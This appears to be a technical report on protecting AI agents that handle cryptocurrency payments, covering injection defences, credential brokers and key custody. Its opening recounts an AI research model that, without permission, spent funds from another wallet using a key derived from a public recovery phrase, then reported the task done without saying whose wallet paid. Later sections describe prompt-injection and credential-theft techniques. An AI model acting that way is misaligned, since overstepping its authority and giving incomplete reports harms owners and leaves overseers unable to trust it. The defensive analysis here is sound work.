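On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model exceeded its authority although nobody had attacked it. According to the company's report, as summarised in The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and had been asked to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy programs on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Deploying programs there requires a fee in Sepolia's own ether, which has no market value. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

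The model first tried to get free test ether from services for developers. When this failed, it wrote a script that used common recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which wallet software computes private keys. Developers publish some of these phrases for testing, so anyone can derive the keys. The script checked 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model then signed the transaction with that wallet's private key.

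The model's recorded reasoning includes the question of whether using these funds was ethical. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's conclusion that money controlled by a publicly known phrase was "effectively abandoned". The model also noted Sepolia's ether was worthless. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own view of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission.

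This case doesn't show that the model would have taken real money, since it justified its action partly by the test funds' lack of value. Its other justification, that the key was public, is more worrying because it applies equally to an exposed key for a wallet holding real ether, even though the owner has not given anyone permission to use it.

The model reported that it had completed the task but did not mention whose wallet had paid. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes this as hiding the act, but the omission alone does not show that the model intended to deceive. OpenAI learned of the incident only on 25 September, three months later. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) attributes the discovery to an audit of earlier runs. A firm should therefore reconcile its payments against the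 ledger rather than rely on an agent's account of what it did.

The incident also shows a gap in the protection a separate signer offers. OpenAI's model could run code and reach the internet, so it found a key, signed the transaction itself and broadcast it. Such a transaction would never reach a policy engine in front of the firm's signer.

Suppose the firm's operating wallet runs out of ether for network fees while the agent is trying to pay the paper merchant. If the agent can run commands and the treasury key is in a settings file, the agent might use that key for the same reason OpenAI's model used the test wallet. Keeping the treasury key out of reach prevents this. To stop the agent from using a stranger's wallet, the firm also has to restrict what code the agent can run and which internet addresses it can contact. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against live internet access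 in similar cases, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets online.

### Limiting what the model's text can do

The easiest defence is to keep secrets out of everything the model reads. The router that took ether could do so only because a private key passed through it, and the 17 routers that touched cloud credentials had likewise received those credentials. A secret broker lets the agent use a service without putting the credential in a prompt. Confidential invoices still pass through the router, but reading an invoice does not let anyone spend the firm's money.

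The firm can also replace free text with typed proposals, which have fixed fields and permitted values. A payment proposal might contain only a supplier number from 1 to 20, an invoice number and an amount in cents. The orchestrator rejects anything else, and a separate program looks up the supplier's address. The model has no field for a stranger's address. Bankr's bot, by contrast, took the recipient from a sentence on a social network.

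A fixed format is not enough by itself. If the form had an open field for the recipient's address, the Morse code attack could still have resulted in a valid form. A router can also change the amount and still produce a valid form. Protection comes from limiting the permitted values and checking them outside the model.

Removing unnecessary tools has a similar effect. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes a small pilot with an agent built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, covering six tasks with 108 runs per arrangement. Injected instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with ordinary tool calls, and in none when the agent had only about 2.4 tools available on average. The attacks failed mostly because the tool the attacker wanted was missing, even though the model was no better at recognising them.

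That arrangement used an automatic selector to choose the tools for each task, and the selector proved easy to manipulate. When a malicious tool's description included an instruction to always choose it, a selector based on a language model did so in all 39 tasks. Two milder descriptions never worked. These rates are weak evidence about attacks in general because they come from only one malicious tool, but they are reason enough for the firm's staff to set a fixed list of tools themselves.

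### Separating the plan from the data

An agent that reads invoices has to expose some model to text from outsiders. The firm can have a model without tools read the invoices, and let another model that never sees them decide what to do. An instruction injected into an invoice then reaches a model that cannot act on it.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a program that enforces this separation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text, and an interpreter that carries out the plan. Suppose the firm's accountant asks such a system to pay the paper merchant's latest invoice.

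1. The privileged model sees the accountant's request but not the invoice. It writes a plan to open the invoice, extract the amount, look up the merchant's address on the supplier list, and pay.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns $400. It cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the plan and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter applies the firm's policy, which might require the address to come from the supplier list.

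A sentence hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that reads the invoice does not write the plan. The sentence might cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, but the interpreter would block a payment to an address that came from an invoice.

The amount is harder to protect because it has to come from the invoice. If a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return a wrong amount, such as $4,000, the interpreter will correctly record where the number came from but won't detect that it is wrong. The firm needs something to compare the amount with, such as its own purchase order.

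In tests with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the material they read, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on the tasks as comparable to that of an agent without this protection. This is impressive because a system can easily become safe by refusing to do much. But the result applies only to injected text and depends on somebody having written suitable policies for each tool.

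CaMeL also has to receive the privileged model's plan intact. If both models sit behind the same malicious router, the router can rewrite the plan before it reaches the interpreter. The interpreter would then check the attacker's plan against the firm's policy. That policy might still stop the payment, but separating the plan from the data would no longer help. Tampered weights in the privileged model cause the same problem.

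For routine invoices, the firm may not need a model to plan. The steps are the same each time, so its staff can write them as an ordinary program and use a language model only to read the invoice. Attackers then have no privileged model to target, but the agent can do only one job.

### Would a more robust model be enough?

Dividing the system may become less necessary as developers train models to ignore injected instructions more reliably. Each improvement reduces the number of prompt injection attacks that get through, which gives some reason to see the division as a temporary measure that a firm could drop once it can trust the model, but this reasoning is weaker for the other failures.

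| Failure | More robust model | Attested router | CaMeL | Supplier list outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Fewer attacks succeed | No effect | Stops them from changing the plan | Blocks unknown recipients |
| Tampered weights | No help if the tampering comes later | No effect | Little help if the planning model is affected | Blocks unknown recipients |
| Dishonest router | No effect | Prevents reading and rewriting | Little help if the plan passes through the router | Blocks unknown recipients |
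| Model exceeds its authority | Helps only if it also respects permissions better | No effect | Limits the model to permitted tool calls | Covers only the firm's own wallet |

Even for prompt injection, a low failure rate may not be low enough. If a model follows an injected instruction once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 invoices has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and a real attacker would also learn from failures and change the wording. Repeated attempts don't help against the supplier list, which rejects any address that isn't on it.

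The Grok incident shows another difficulty with relying on robustness. Decoding Morse code is harmless for a chatbot, and Grok's reply became dangerous only because another company's software treated it as a payment order. Grok's developers could train it never to tag a payment bot on a stranger's behalf, but to prevent similar incidents they would have to anticipate every system that might act on its replies, including ones other companies have yet to build.

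In OpenAI's test-wallet incident, the model considered whether it had permission and reached the wrong conclusion. The incident involved no deception or hostile instruction, so training against prompt injection would not obviously have changed that conclusion. Better judgement about permissions would have helped, but OpenAI needed an audit to discover that the model lacked it.

A better model is still worth having, because some bad payments break no rules, such as paying an invoice for paper that never arrived. A capable model might detect that the invoice does not match the delivery records. The firm can use the model to flag or withhold payments that its rules allow, as long as the model cannot approve payments that the rules forbid.

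## How can an agent use a secret without holding it?

Before the firm's agent can pay the paper merchant its $400, it has to log in to an email provider, an accounting service and a wallet service. Each login uses a secret, a value that grants access to whoever has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service receiving an ordinary API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one, because it checks only for possession of the key.

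The firm can supply these secrets in four ways, which differ in what an attacker would find in the agent's memory and how long the attacker could use it.

| Arrangement | What the attacker finds | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | The secret, often alongside many others | Until someone cancels it at the provider |
| Vault that hands the secret to the agent | Every secret fetched so far, and perhaps the login to the vault | Until the next replacement, or longer if the vault login still works |
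| Broker that attaches the secret to requests | A placeholder or reference, plus the replies the agent received | While the attacker can send requests as the agent |
| Short-lived credential for one service or action | A token with narrow powers | Usually minutes, or a single use |

### Secrets in files and environment variables

In February 2026, an AI agent called Owockibot leaked the key to its wallet, and its owner lost about $2,100. A similar leak could cost the firm $5,000, or $100,000 if the agent's settings file also contained the treasury key.

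An attacker may be able to get such a key without breaking in. Alqithami describes attackers asking an agent to print its environment variables for debugging, or to paste its configuration so that they can "help". Other programs on the machine can read the same files. When StepSecurity, a security company, tested a cryptocurrency trading bot with a dummy wallet key, malicious software packages sent the file containing the key off the machine.

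Agents also expose secrets by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and found 520 that leaked credentials, 83 of them malicious. The most common mistake was printing a secret while debugging. In an ordinary program, that output might stay in a log, but agent software often adds it to the model's context. An attacker can then use an injected instruction to get the secret from the model, and any router on the inference path can read it.

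*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) suggests this is rarer than automated searches imply. Its search of another collection flagged 2,511 skills, 433 of which had signs of a credential near the print command. Only 22 of these printed a real secret, while the rest printed things like web addresses, file paths or masked previews. The search also missed some leaks, and it could not find secrets that appear only when a skill runs. Chen and colleagues ran the skills in their collection and confirmed that 352, or about 2%, exposed secrets through printed or similar output.

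Deleting a leaked secret from a file does not stop it from working. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 code repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner has to cancel the old credential with the service that issued it.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's machine had 12 API keys in a file that runs when a user logs in. On two machines, every user could read the configuration file holding the agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no serious findings. The company removed the keys from the login files and corrected the permissions the same day, but anyone who had already copied a key could use it until the company cancelled it.

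The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests an ordinary scanning program as one alternative. That seems the better choice, since searching files for keys does not require a language model.

### Vaults and rotation

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them to programs that identify themselves. The agent fetches a key when it starts, so nobody has to put one in its settings file. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a typical setup in which an application keeps its model-provider keys in Amazon's vault service and can have them replaced automatically.

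Rotation means replacing secrets regularly. The firm creates a second key at the provider, puts it in the vault, waits until the agent is using it, and cancels the old one. If the firm does this every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 15 days on average. That is much better than a key that works for years, but a thief can still order a payment within minutes of stealing the key.

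Once an agent fetches a key, an attacker can still read it from the agent's memory. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) note in *CapSeal* that conventional secret managers are designed on the assumption that the application using them is trustworthy. This is a poor assumption for an agent that takes instructions from text. Rotating keys also fails if the attacker copies the agent's vault login, because the attacker can then fetch each new key.

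A vault is also an attractive target because it holds many secrets. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its platform, and advised them to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites the incident as evidence that agent platforms concentrate credentials, but cautions that the incident does not show that the intruder took or used every secret.

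### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent must use a secret broker to compare the paper merchant's invoice with the firm's purchase order, which is in the accounting service. The steps below draw on CapSeal, the prototype by Jin and colleagues, and on a second design. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes this second design, an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the one it runs on.

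1. **Agent identity.** The orchestrator connects to the broker through a local channel. In CapSeal, the operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so a program cannot simply claim to be the agent.
2. **Named connector.** The orchestrator asks to use the "accounting" connector to read one purchase order. A connector is a stored record that links a service's address to its credential. CapSeal checks the request against its policy and returns a handle, a temporary reference that works only in this session and only for the approved kind of request.
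3. **Destination check.** The orchestrator sends the handle with the details of the request. The broker checks the address, the type of request, its size and its format. Tracekit Box looks up the service's network address itself and connects to exactly the address it checked, so an attacker cannot redirect the request between the check and the connection.
4. **Attached credential.** The broker adds the accounting key to the request and sends it over an encrypted connection.
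5. **Filtered response.** The broker searches the reply for the key and removes it if it appears. Tracekit Box also looks for the key in several common encodings.
6. **Log entry.** The broker records which secret it used and where it sent it, but not the secret's value. The agent receives the purchase order.

CapSeal also numbers and timestamps each request, so an attacker who records one cannot send it again.

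Tracekit Box lets existing software work with few changes by giving the agent a placeholder that looks like a key. The agent's software puts the placeholder in its request, and the broker replaces it with the real key. The broker does this only in one specified header (a labelled field at the start of a web request) and only for approved addresses. An attacker who copies the placeholder can't use it from another computer.

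Maiti describes a similar broker that runs as a sidecar, a helper container beside the agent's own. The agent sends a model request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. It also limits the size, destination and rate of requests. Maiti says this eliminates the kind of credential exposure found in the audit, because the agent's container has no credentials to expose. The argument is sound, but the audit did not test sidecars, because the company was still moving to the system that includes them and the audited agents ran without them.

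### Do brokers keep secrets hidden?

CapSeal's abstract mentions an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports a small set of scripted tests. In the tests that used a prompt to try to obtain a web API key, the two comparison systems, which gave the agent direct access to the key, revealed it in every run, while CapSeal never did. This is a useful check that the prototype works, but the result follows almost directly from the design, since CapSeal's agent never receives the key and so cannot print it.

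In the same tests, Jin and colleagues also tried to make the agents use credentials for forbidden addresses and commands. None of the systems did so, including those without CapSeal's protection, so the tests don't show that CapSeal's checks prevented misuse. Speed is less of a concern, since CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request to a server on the same machine.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product that works as a broker despite its name. The researchers work for Corvic. They gave sandboxed code access to a GitHub connector and confirmed that the code could make an authenticated request without having the credential. This check matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

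They then looked for the credential in places where an attacker might find it. It did not appear in the process's 20 environment variables or in the request as the code prepared it, and none of 12 common credential files existed. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and none returned the credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed because it lacked authentication, so the product had not sent GitHub's credential there in a usable form. All 16 security checks in two experiments gave the expected result.

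One connector, for the economic data service FRED, did not work because the broker put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. The error did not expose the key, but it showed that somebody still has to configure each service correctly. The researchers did not test redirects, refreshing expired credentials, or attacks through an approved service that an attacker had taken over. Sixteen checks by the product's own developers are a reasonable start, but an independent attack on the system would be much more informative.

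On a scale where 25 is the most serious, they judge that the broker lowers the risk of a secret being pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. For a connector with too many permissions, the score falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a credential does not reduce what the service lets its holder do.

### Credentials for a few minutes or one action

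The firm can also limit the damage from a stolen credential by giving the agent one that expires soon. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last five minutes. The issuer cuts off an agent by refusing to renew its token, which takes up to five minutes to have full effect, and each renewal adds a delay. A service could instead check with the issuer that each token it receives is still valid, which makes cancellation faster but slows every request.

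An attacker who still controls the agent may be able to renew the token. Cancelling the original credential may not be enough to stop them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that a token may already have produced other tokens or started jobs that no longer depend on it. If the wallet service has accepted a payment for processing, cancelling the agent's token may not stop the payment.

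A short-lived credential can still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an "email.send" permission, which does not specify who should receive the email or why. A five-minute permission to make payments would have the same weakness.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that authorizes one exact action. The model never receives credentials for the payment service and can only propose a payment. If the control system approves the proposal, it issues a token containing a hash of the action, a maximum cost and an expiry time. A token to pay the paper merchant $400 would not work for $900 or for another recipient, because either change would produce a different hash. The token also stops working if the data behind the decision changes before the payment. The token does not help if the control system approves the wrong payment.

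*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) describes the most elaborate of these proposals, which adapts passkeys. Passkeys replace website passwords with private keys stored on users' devices. The browser determines which website a key is for, so a fake website cannot trick the user into using the key for the real one.

For an agent, the process would work as follows.

1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key in secure hardware for one agent and one service.
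2. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists what the agent may do there, when its authority expires and which actions need fresh approval.
3. When the agent connects, the software that runs it takes the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot supply a different address.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the service's challenge, a value that the service has not used before. For a risky action, it first sends the exact details to the person's device for approval.
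5. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. Copying the token alone is useless.

This would protect against several of the thefts described above. An attacker who read the agent's memory would find a token that does not work elsewhere, and the key would remain in the hardware. But Ganesan has not built a full version or measured how well it works. Services would also have to accept these credentials, and for those that do not, the design falls back on a broker that holds ordinary tokens.

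The design also has a weakness on desktop computers, where most operating systems cannot prove which program asked the hardware for a signature. The authenticator is meant to serve only programs it started, but Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator access can defeat this check. The attacker could then use the key without copying it.

### Misusing the broker

Someone who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker. If the accounting connector can change a supplier's bank details as well as read purchase orders, an injected instruction can make the agent change those details without revealing the key. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box does not evaluate what the agent sends to an approved service. The firm should therefore give the agent a connector that can only read purchase orders, and preferably create a separate key at the accounting service with the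 same restriction.

Filtering responses is not fully reliable either. A broker can detect a key that a service includes in an error message if the key appears in a form the broker recognises. A malicious service could return the key backwards or in several pieces, and the filter would probably miss it. A broker that sends keys only to trustworthy services mostly avoids this problem.

Some services also return secrets that the broker does not already have. If the accounting service lets users create API keys, the agent could request one and receive it in an ordinary response. The broker checks responses for the old key, so it would not remove the new one. ElizaOS's function for exporting private keys would expose a secret in the same way. The broker has to block these requests, because filtering the responses may not catch the secrets.

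### The broker's first credential

The broker needs its own credential to access the secrets, such as the key to an encrypted file or the login for a vault. Putting that login in a second vault doesn't remove the need for a credential, because the broker then has to log in to the second vault.

Tracekit Box can take the real secret from an environment variable on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine. Keeping a secret in an environment variable failed for Owockibot, but it is safer here because the agent cannot read the host's variables from inside its virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the host can still read them, and Ghosh's guarantees assume that the host is secure. CapSeal likewise does not claim to protect against attackers with administrator access to the broker's machine.

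A cloud provider can remove the need for a stored first credential by identifying the machine or program itself and issuing it a temporary credential. Programs often collect this credential from a fixed internal address called a metadata endpoint. An agent that can reach the endpoint may also be able to collect the broker's credential and use it to get everything in the vault. The Corvic researchers therefore checked that their sandbox could not reach two such endpoints, and Tracekit Box blocks them even if someone adds them to the list of approved addresses.

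Hardware can provide a stronger starting point for trust. In Ganesan's cloud design, the agent's environment receives its keys only after passing attestation, the same kind of check that AEGIS uses. The firm must still trust the hardware maker and whoever decides which software is acceptable. Every arrangement starts by trusting something, but the firm can keep it away from the agent and limit who can change it.

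The agent's access to the broker raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If the agent identifies itself with a password in its settings file, a thief can copy the password and send requests from another computer. A local channel is safer because a thief can use it only from the same machine.

### When a credential is worth as much as the private key

Suppose the firm moves the operating wallet's private key into a separate signer and gives the agent an API credential for the signer. If the signer accepts any transaction from whoever presents that credential, a thief who copies it can take the full $5,000 in one transfer, just as if they had stolen the private key. If the credential also works for the treasury wallet, the thief can take all $100,000.

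The firm can cancel the credential, which it cannot do with the private key, but the thief may need only a few seconds to move the money. Making the credential expire after five minutes therefore does little to protect the money already in the wallet.

Signatures can also remain valid after the credential used to request them stops working. An ordinary signed Ethereum transaction has no expiry date. While the credential works, a thief could request several signed transfers with different nonces and keep them. If the firm later adds money to the wallet, the thief can broadcast the transfer whose nonce is next for that account. To prevent this, the firm would have to use up those nonces with its own transactions or move to a new account.

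Jin and colleagues had similar concerns about SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. They decided against letting the agent request signatures from an SSH key it couldn't see, because a reusable signing service would still give it too much power. CapSeal's broker instead runs a specific approved command on a specific computer. A payment broker should likewise accept a request to pay a known supplier for a particular invoice, rather than a request to sign whatever data the agent provides.

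The policy engine, not the agent, should hold the credential for the signer. An attacker who reads the agent's memory then finds no credential that the signer will accept, and has to submit payment requests to the policy engine, which checks them like any others. But if the signer relies entirely on the policy engine's approval, the firm has to guard the policy engine's credential as carefully as the private key.

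## Where should the signing key be kept?

Even if only the policy engine can call the signer, the private key still has to be stored somewhere. The firm can keep it in a cloud key service, its own hardware security module (HSM), or a TEE, or split it among several parties using threshold signing. All four make the key harder to copy than if it were in a settings file. They differ in who could get a signature without copying the key, and in how the owner regains lost access.

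| Custody | Where the whole key exists | Who could still get a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key service | In the provider's HSMs | Any program the key's access policy permits, and anyone who can edit that policy |
| HSM | In the firm's device and its backups | Anyone with the operator's login and a connection to the device |
| TEE | In protected memory during signing, and encrypted elsewhere | Anyone with the right credentials, and anyone who can change which program receives the key |
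| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if the parties create it jointly | Any group of parties large enough to sign |

### HSMs and cloud key services

An HSM is a dedicated device that uses keys internally and does not export them in readable form. To create a key, the device picks a random number, keeps it, and returns only the public key. To pay the paper merchant, the wallet infrastructure logs in to the device and sends it a hash of the transaction, and the device returns a signature.

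The firm also needs an encrypted copy of the key in a second HSM, because it would lose the money if it lost the only copy. It can require several employees to restore this backup together using smart cards. If enough of them collude, they can load the key into a device they control.

A cloud key service typically uses hardware security modules (HSMs) that a provider runs for many customers. The provider backs up the keys, and the customer's access policy determines which programs may use each one. Customers usually recover a key by regaining access to the cloud account, since most cannot export it. An administrator who can edit the policy can grant themselves permission to sign, and the customer also has to trust the provider's controls.

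An HSM or key service that receives only a hash can check who is asking for a signature but not who will receive the money, so it cannot detect an injected payment.

Cloud products with similar names can protect a signing key very differently. An agent that signs with Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) does not receive the private key, but Amazon's Secrets Manager is a vault, so an agent that fetches its wallet key from there has the key in memory. A reader commenting on *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recommended both services in the mistaken belief that neither would give the agent the key.

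### Releasing a key only to an approved program

A signer in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can run a program that reads the whole transaction before signing it. Coinbase uses a TEE to protect its developer customers' wallet keys, according to an AWS blog post by one engineer from Coinbase and one from AWS. The signer runs in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine without permanent storage or ordinary network access. Even the host machine's administrator cannot log in to it.

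When a customer creates a wallet, the signer generates the private key inside the enclave and encrypts it with a data key unique to that wallet. A master key in KMS encrypts the data key. The encrypted private key goes into Coinbase's database, because the enclave keeps nothing after it stops.

To use the key again, the signer must use remote attestation to prove to KMS that it is the approved program. AEGIS used the same process to identify the software on a router.

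1. Developers package the signer, its operating-system kernel and its other software in one file.
2. When the enclave starts, Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, computes hashes of that file. These hashes are the program's measurements. The hypervisor signs a statement containing them.
3. The signer sends this statement to KMS with a request to decrypt the wallet's data key.
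4. KMS checks the signature on the statement and compares the measurements with those in the master key's access policy. If they match, it returns the data key in a form that only the enclave can read.
5. The signer decrypts the private key, signs the transaction, and returns only the signature.

A program with even one changed line has a different measurement, so KMS refuses its request.

Each customer request needs two credentials. Coinbase's ordinary servers check an API key, and the enclave checks a signature made with a separate key called the Wallet Secret. An attacker who takes over the ordinary servers therefore cannot forge a customer's request. Because a thief might steal both credentials, the signer also applies the customer's rules on destinations and amounts. Signing inside the enclave typically takes less than 200 milliseconds.

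Someone who can change both the signer's code and the KMS policy could still approve a program that ignores those rules. The design also depends on Amazon, which runs the hypervisor, the hardware and KMS.

### Losing the credential for a TEE

According to Coinbase's *Security* page, a customer who loses the Wallet Secret can delete it and create another in the web portal. This prevents a lost file from locking the customer out of a wallet, but it makes the portal account a target for attackers. Coinbase recommends protecting the account with a physical security key or passkey and advises against relying mainly on text messages.

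MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) proposes a similar signer with a different method of recovery. The agent's software has an "agent key" that authenticates its requests and encrypts the wallet's private key. The owner needs the existing agent key to replace it, so an owner who loses it would need another copy of the private key to recover the wallet.

MetaMask's design also lets the client export the encrypted private key and decrypt it with the agent key. A thief with the agent key and a copy of the database could decrypt the private key without using the enclave, and so avoid the enclave's spending limits. A firm that adopts this design should keep the agent key away from any software the model can control.

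*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* suggests running the whole agent, along with its private key, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This protects both from a dishonest server operator, but it doesn't separate the signer from the rest of the agent, so it is safer to put only the signer in the TEE.

### What attestation can miss

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. It can also miss files that affect how the program runs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a flaw in WhatsApp's system for processing private messages with AI. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the program. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the measurement.

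Withdrawing approval from a faulty program can also fail. Cantina's *Coinbase* report, a review of another Coinbase system that uses Nitro Enclaves, describes a registry of approved measurements. Removing a measurement from it did not invalidate signers that had already registered under that measurement. Coinbase fixed this flaw, but it shows why an owner who withdraws approval from a program also has to cancel any authority the program already has.

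### The physical attacks of 2025

Three research projects in 2025 broke the protection of server TEEs. All three required physical access to the server because the researchers placed a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Inferred secrets by watching encrypted memory |
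| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted signing keys and forged attestations |

Vendors and some users had treated such attacks as too expensive for most criminals. The Battering RAM device cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where some of its developers work. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. That attack also required control of the server's operating system.

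The processors attacked in TEE.fail encrypted the same data at the same memory location in the same way each time. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers obtained an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign false statements that software was running in a TEE. A key service that relied on these statements could release a wallet key to an attacker's computer.

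A compromise does more damage when many machines hold the same key. Secret Network, a blockchain for programs that keep their data private, kept the same master key in every validator's TEE. Chuang and colleagues got that key by attacking one node, which broke confidentiality for the whole network.

Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both replied that their products do not aim to prevent physical attacks. AMD plans no mitigation. In response to the other two attacks, Intel pointed to a memory-protection mode on newer processors that helps against Battering RAM, and advised customers to know how well a machine's owner physically protects it.

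This answer is more reasonable for a guarded data centre than for a network that anyone can join with their own server. On such a network, the person with physical access may be the one the TEE is supposed to keep out. Chuang and colleagues report that some networks have begun checking machines' locations or accepting only particular processors. KU Leuven notes that maintenance staff could carry out the attack even in a data centre.

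Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious cloud host to defeat the TEE on AMD's Zen 5 servers, reading protected memory and forging attestations. AMD did treat this flaw as its responsibility, and published patches for three generations of processors in April 2026.

These results concern Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Coinbase's signer uses Nitro Enclaves, which get their isolation and attestation from Amazon's own system, so the results do not directly show that an attacker could break the signer. Customers of Amazon's system have to trust its staff and the physical security of its buildings instead.

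### Splitting a key into shares

With threshold signing, no single machine holds the whole key. At least a set number of parties must cooperate to sign, such as any two out of three. The method builds on secret sharing, which divides a number into shares so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 5, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. Somebody chooses a random number, such as 4, and uses it as the slope of a line:

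f(x) = 5 + 4x

The key is f(0), where the line crosses the vertical axis. The three parties receive other points on the line.

| Party | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 4 × 1 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 4 × 3 = 17 | 6 |

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can find the key. Parties 1 and 2, for example, calculate 2 × 9 − 2 = 16 and divide by 11, which leaves a remainder of 5, the key. Party 1 on its own knows only that the line passes through 9. There is one such line for every possible key from 0 to 10, so party 1 can't learn anything about the key from its share. Real systems replace 11 with a number of about 78 digits.

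In this example, whoever chose the line knew the key. To avoid this, each party can choose its own random line and send every other party one point on it. Each party's share is the sum of the points for its own position, including the one from its own line. The key is the sum of the values where the lines cross the axis, and no party knows that sum.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

When two parties each hold a share of the signing key, they can sign a payment by each calculating part of the signature and adding the parts. If they combined their shares instead, the whole key would briefly exist on one machine, where an attacker could copy it.

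This is easiest to see with a Schnorr signature, which some blockchains use. Its main number is *r* + *e* × key, where *r* is a random number used only once and *e* is a hash that depends on the payment. Suppose *e* is 3, party 1 chooses 5 as its part of *r*, and party 2 chooses 9.

1. Party 1 has the share 9, which counts twice in the formula for the key. It calculates 5 + 3 × 2 × 9 = 59, which leaves a remainder of 4.
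2. Party 2 has the share 2, which the formula subtracts. It calculates 9 − 3 × 2 = 3.
3. They add the results to get 7.

The whole key would give (5 + 9) + 3 × 5 = 29, which also leaves a remainder of 7. Each party revealed only its result, and its random number hid its share of the key.

Ordinary Ethereum accounts use another type of signature, ECDSA, which requires the parties to multiply secret numbers as well as add them. The parties exchange further messages to do this without revealing their shares. The finished signature looks the same as one from a single signer.

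MetaMask found that signing with five parties took four to five seconds, and chose a trusted execution environment (TEE) for its server wallet partly for that reason. The delay could matter to a trading agent, but hardly to one that pays 20 suppliers.

If one party loses its share, the other two can move the money to a new wallet. An attacker needs two shares to sign, but could copy them at different times. The parties can guard against this by regularly refreshing their shares. In the example, they could add the line 3*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0, so it leaves the key unchanged. The shares 9, 2 and 6 become 1, 8 and 4. An attacker with party 1's old share and party 2's new one would calculate 2 × 9 − 8 = 10, which is the wrong key.

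These measures protect the key from theft, but the parties can still sign a bad payment. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* proposes giving a share of the key to each of several copies of an agent, which would have to agree on a payment before signing it. This helps if an attacker breaks into one server. But if every copy runs the same model and reads the same malicious invoice, they may all agree to pay the attacker.

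### Flaws in threshold-signing software

The mathematics protects the shares only if the software performs every check the security proof requires. *Audit-Report Coinbase cb-mpc Library Crypto 12.2024* (Heiderich, Kobeissi and Bleichenbacher, 2025), written for the security company Cure53, reports two vulnerabilities in Coinbase's threshold-signing library, both in the function that refreshes shares.

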